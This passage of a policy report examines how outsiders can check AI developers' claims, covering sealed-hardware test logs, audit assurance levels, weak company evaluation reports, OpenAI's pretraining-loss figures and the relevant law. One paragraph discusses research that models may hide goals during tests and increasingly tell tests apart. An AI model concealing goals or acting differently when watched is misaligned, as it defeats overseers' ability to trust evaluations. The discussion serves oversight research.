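6. Customers can later use the model inside a similar environment, which refuses to start if the model's hash does not match the log. Each answer comes with a signature linking it to the tested model.

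Publishing a hash of the tested model would have exposed the Llama 4 problem, because the downloadable model would have had a different hash.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and ran three benchmarks on it, with 500 prompts each. The prototype's sealed environment could not use graphics chips and had little memory, so they tested a small Llama model in compressed form. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the compressed model scored 51.4%, and the full version scored 58.9% on a graphics chip. Some of that gap comes from other differences in the set-up, but a signed score for a compressed model still only approximates the original model's score.

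The prototype was also slow and expensive. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. The paper's introduction gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but the prices in its results ($5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens) give a ratio of about 48. The lower figure appears to be for an ordinary processor without the sealed environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times. Long tests of AI agents would need that improvement. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a simulated network, which would take the prototype 1.7 years to generate.

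Users of this method still have to trust the maker of the hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have broken some earlier sealed environments. Running the same test on several makers' hardware would let readers rely on whichever maker they trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model. A signature also does not make a test good. And if the developer can keep results out of the log, it could run the test ten times and log only the best result, so the log should record the start of each test.

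### Audit levels

These arrangements give outsiders some access, but a reader of the final report may not know how much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice; proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
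| AAL-2 | Findings about the company's risks as a whole, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Findings that take still fewer of the company's statements for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | No significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even the best audits of early 2026 could not rule out that a company had deceived the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, since a model update can make a finding out of date within days. They recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing and AI companies, and standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

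The levels apply to claims about safety and security, such as a claim that a model cannot help someone build a weapon. They would not cover a claim that a model has written a browser. Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits, so the paper is partly advocacy, though its other contributors come from more than two dozen organisations.

### Do company evaluation reports support their conclusions?

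Developers already publish long reports on tests for dangerous capabilities, but many of the 2025 reports did not explain how the results supported the conclusions. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous abilities in biology and related fields, but the numerical results it shared were from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. Its o3 model had matched or clearly beaten human experts on most of the reported tests, but OpenAI did not explain which result would have shown that the model could give such help. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its threshold for concern but did not make clear which tests it based this judgment on.

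In these reports, the companies were mostly claiming that a model could not do something, and weak testing makes such a claim look stronger. Meta had concluded that one of its models lacked dangerous hacking skills. When other researchers repeated the tests with better tools and prompts, the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion may still have been right, but its tests had not shown it.

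Publishing more outputs cannot make every claim checkable. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that ordinary tests can show that a model has a capability, but argue that they cannot prove it lacks a hidden goal, because a model that conceals the goal during the test leaves the same record as one that never had it. METR researchers reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their behaviour from tests of their skills, which makes this concern less hypothetical. The listed releases are therefore much more useful for checking claims that a model can do something than claims that it cannot or would not.

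Some disclosures improved in 2026. Anthropic published a running count of its candidate flaws, and OpenAI said how many mathematics problems it had tried. But OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of its October proofs. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. These examples come from different kinds of disclosure, so they do not establish a general trend. To show one, someone would have to score the same companies' reports from 2025 and 2026 by the same rules.

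### OpenAI's pretraining-loss data

In November 2026 OpenAI released figures that AI companies normally keep secret. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is 0.77. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, for which lower values are better. In this example it is about 2.15, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

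OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) calls the release "great and rare transparency". METR fitted two straight lines to the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

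METR could do this calculation because OpenAI had published the numbers. Repeating the measurement would require the private code and the models as they were straight after pretraining, and customers get neither. An outsider can therefore check METR's arithmetic but has to trust OpenAI that the code was absent from the training data and that every model was given the same test.

Readers have raised several doubts. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. The post calls this possible but doubtful. Another concern is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If two models have the same total loss on a file, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into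 800, the second will have a 25% higher loss per token. If uncorrected, this change could hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again.

Others accept the numbers but dispute the explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once in about March 2026. That would produce the same bend in the curve without a lasting change of pace. The steep line covers less than a year of models, which is too little to tell yet whether it reflects a backlog or a lasting acceleration.

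The figures also leave out whatever a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer made the same criticism when he released his company's curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) nevertheless calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The two companies' curves are hard to compare directly if the companies used different text and tokens.

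OpenAI could make the measurement much easier to check without publishing its code. An auditor could write programs that no model has seen, take them to OpenAI, and watch the company compute each of the 13 models' loss on them. If the bend in the curve appeared again, Ord's concern would be much weaker.

### Why companies withhold evidence

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the loss figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but released them because he considered shared safety measures more urgent. Competition is a real reason to keep a training method or harness private, but a weaker one for leaving out the number of attempts or the hours of human help, since a rival could learn little from these about how to build the system. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and possible buyers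 under strict conditions.

Security is the strongest reason to withhold an unfixed flaw or a prompt that produces a working attack. But it usually justifies only a delay, with a hash published in the meantime, and it seldom justifies withholding totals. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December are an unusually hard case because even naming the affected algorithms might help an attacker.

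Publishing test questions can ruin a test, since later models may learn the answers from the internet. A developer can avoid this by releasing a random tenth of the questions, with the model's answers and marks, and keeping the rest for future use. It can also publish the grading rules in full, unless they give away the answers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, writes that repeating a full set of tests takes substantial time and computing power, and may depend on trade secrets or on equipment that a company cannot safely share. It notes that outsiders need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and that even then a model's answers vary. These are good reasons not to repeat every test. The forum's account suggests instead repeating the results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Saving prompts, outputs and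 costs as a test runs takes far less work than reconstructing them later.

Companies may also fear that candour will be used against them. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a voluntary form with 23 questions that American local governments give to sellers of AI systems. They read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who fill them in or use them. Sellers worried about legal risk, competitors and being misunderstood, and had little to gain from giving detail. Many treated the form as marketing. The coalition that runs the scheme mainly checks that answers are complete, not that they are accurate. The sellers were mostly small firms, so their reasons may not carry over to Anthropic or OpenAI. Still, open-ended questions in a release list would invite the same kind of answer, while requests for a number, a file or a date would leave less room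 for marketing.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Seth and Sankarapu write that the law dropped the civil penalties in an earlier bill, but it has its own penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. A false claim that a model has solved an open problem in geometry would not break this law, though a false claim that it cannot help build a biological weapon could.

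The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter give the EU's AI Office reports on their most capable models, including the results of tests that are supposed to be rigorous and reproducible. The public is entitled only to summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious, large-scale risks. The code does not require companies to give evidence for the claims in a product announcement.

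Consumer protection law comes closest to covering ordinary capability claims. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general text. But a company doesn't have to publish its evidence, and the claim must be one that would matter to a customer, which makes claims about a model that nobody can buy harder to challenge.

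Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule in American securities law, prohibits untrue or misleading statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies. In 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed users' purchases, when workers overseas allegedly did almost all of them by hand. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 increased its legal risk, because it must now file regular public reports, and shareholders who bought on the open market can sue as a group.

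Such shareholders have to show that they lost money because of a misleading statement, and that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless about it. Courts generally treat vague praise, such as "our most capable model yet", as harmless. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that silence alone does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements, although a half-truth can. If Kestrel's maker were a listed company, its 90% figure might count as a half-truth, provided that it raised the share price and the executives knew about the 70 discarded reports. If the company had never mentioned a confirmation rate, this rule would not have required it to reveal one.
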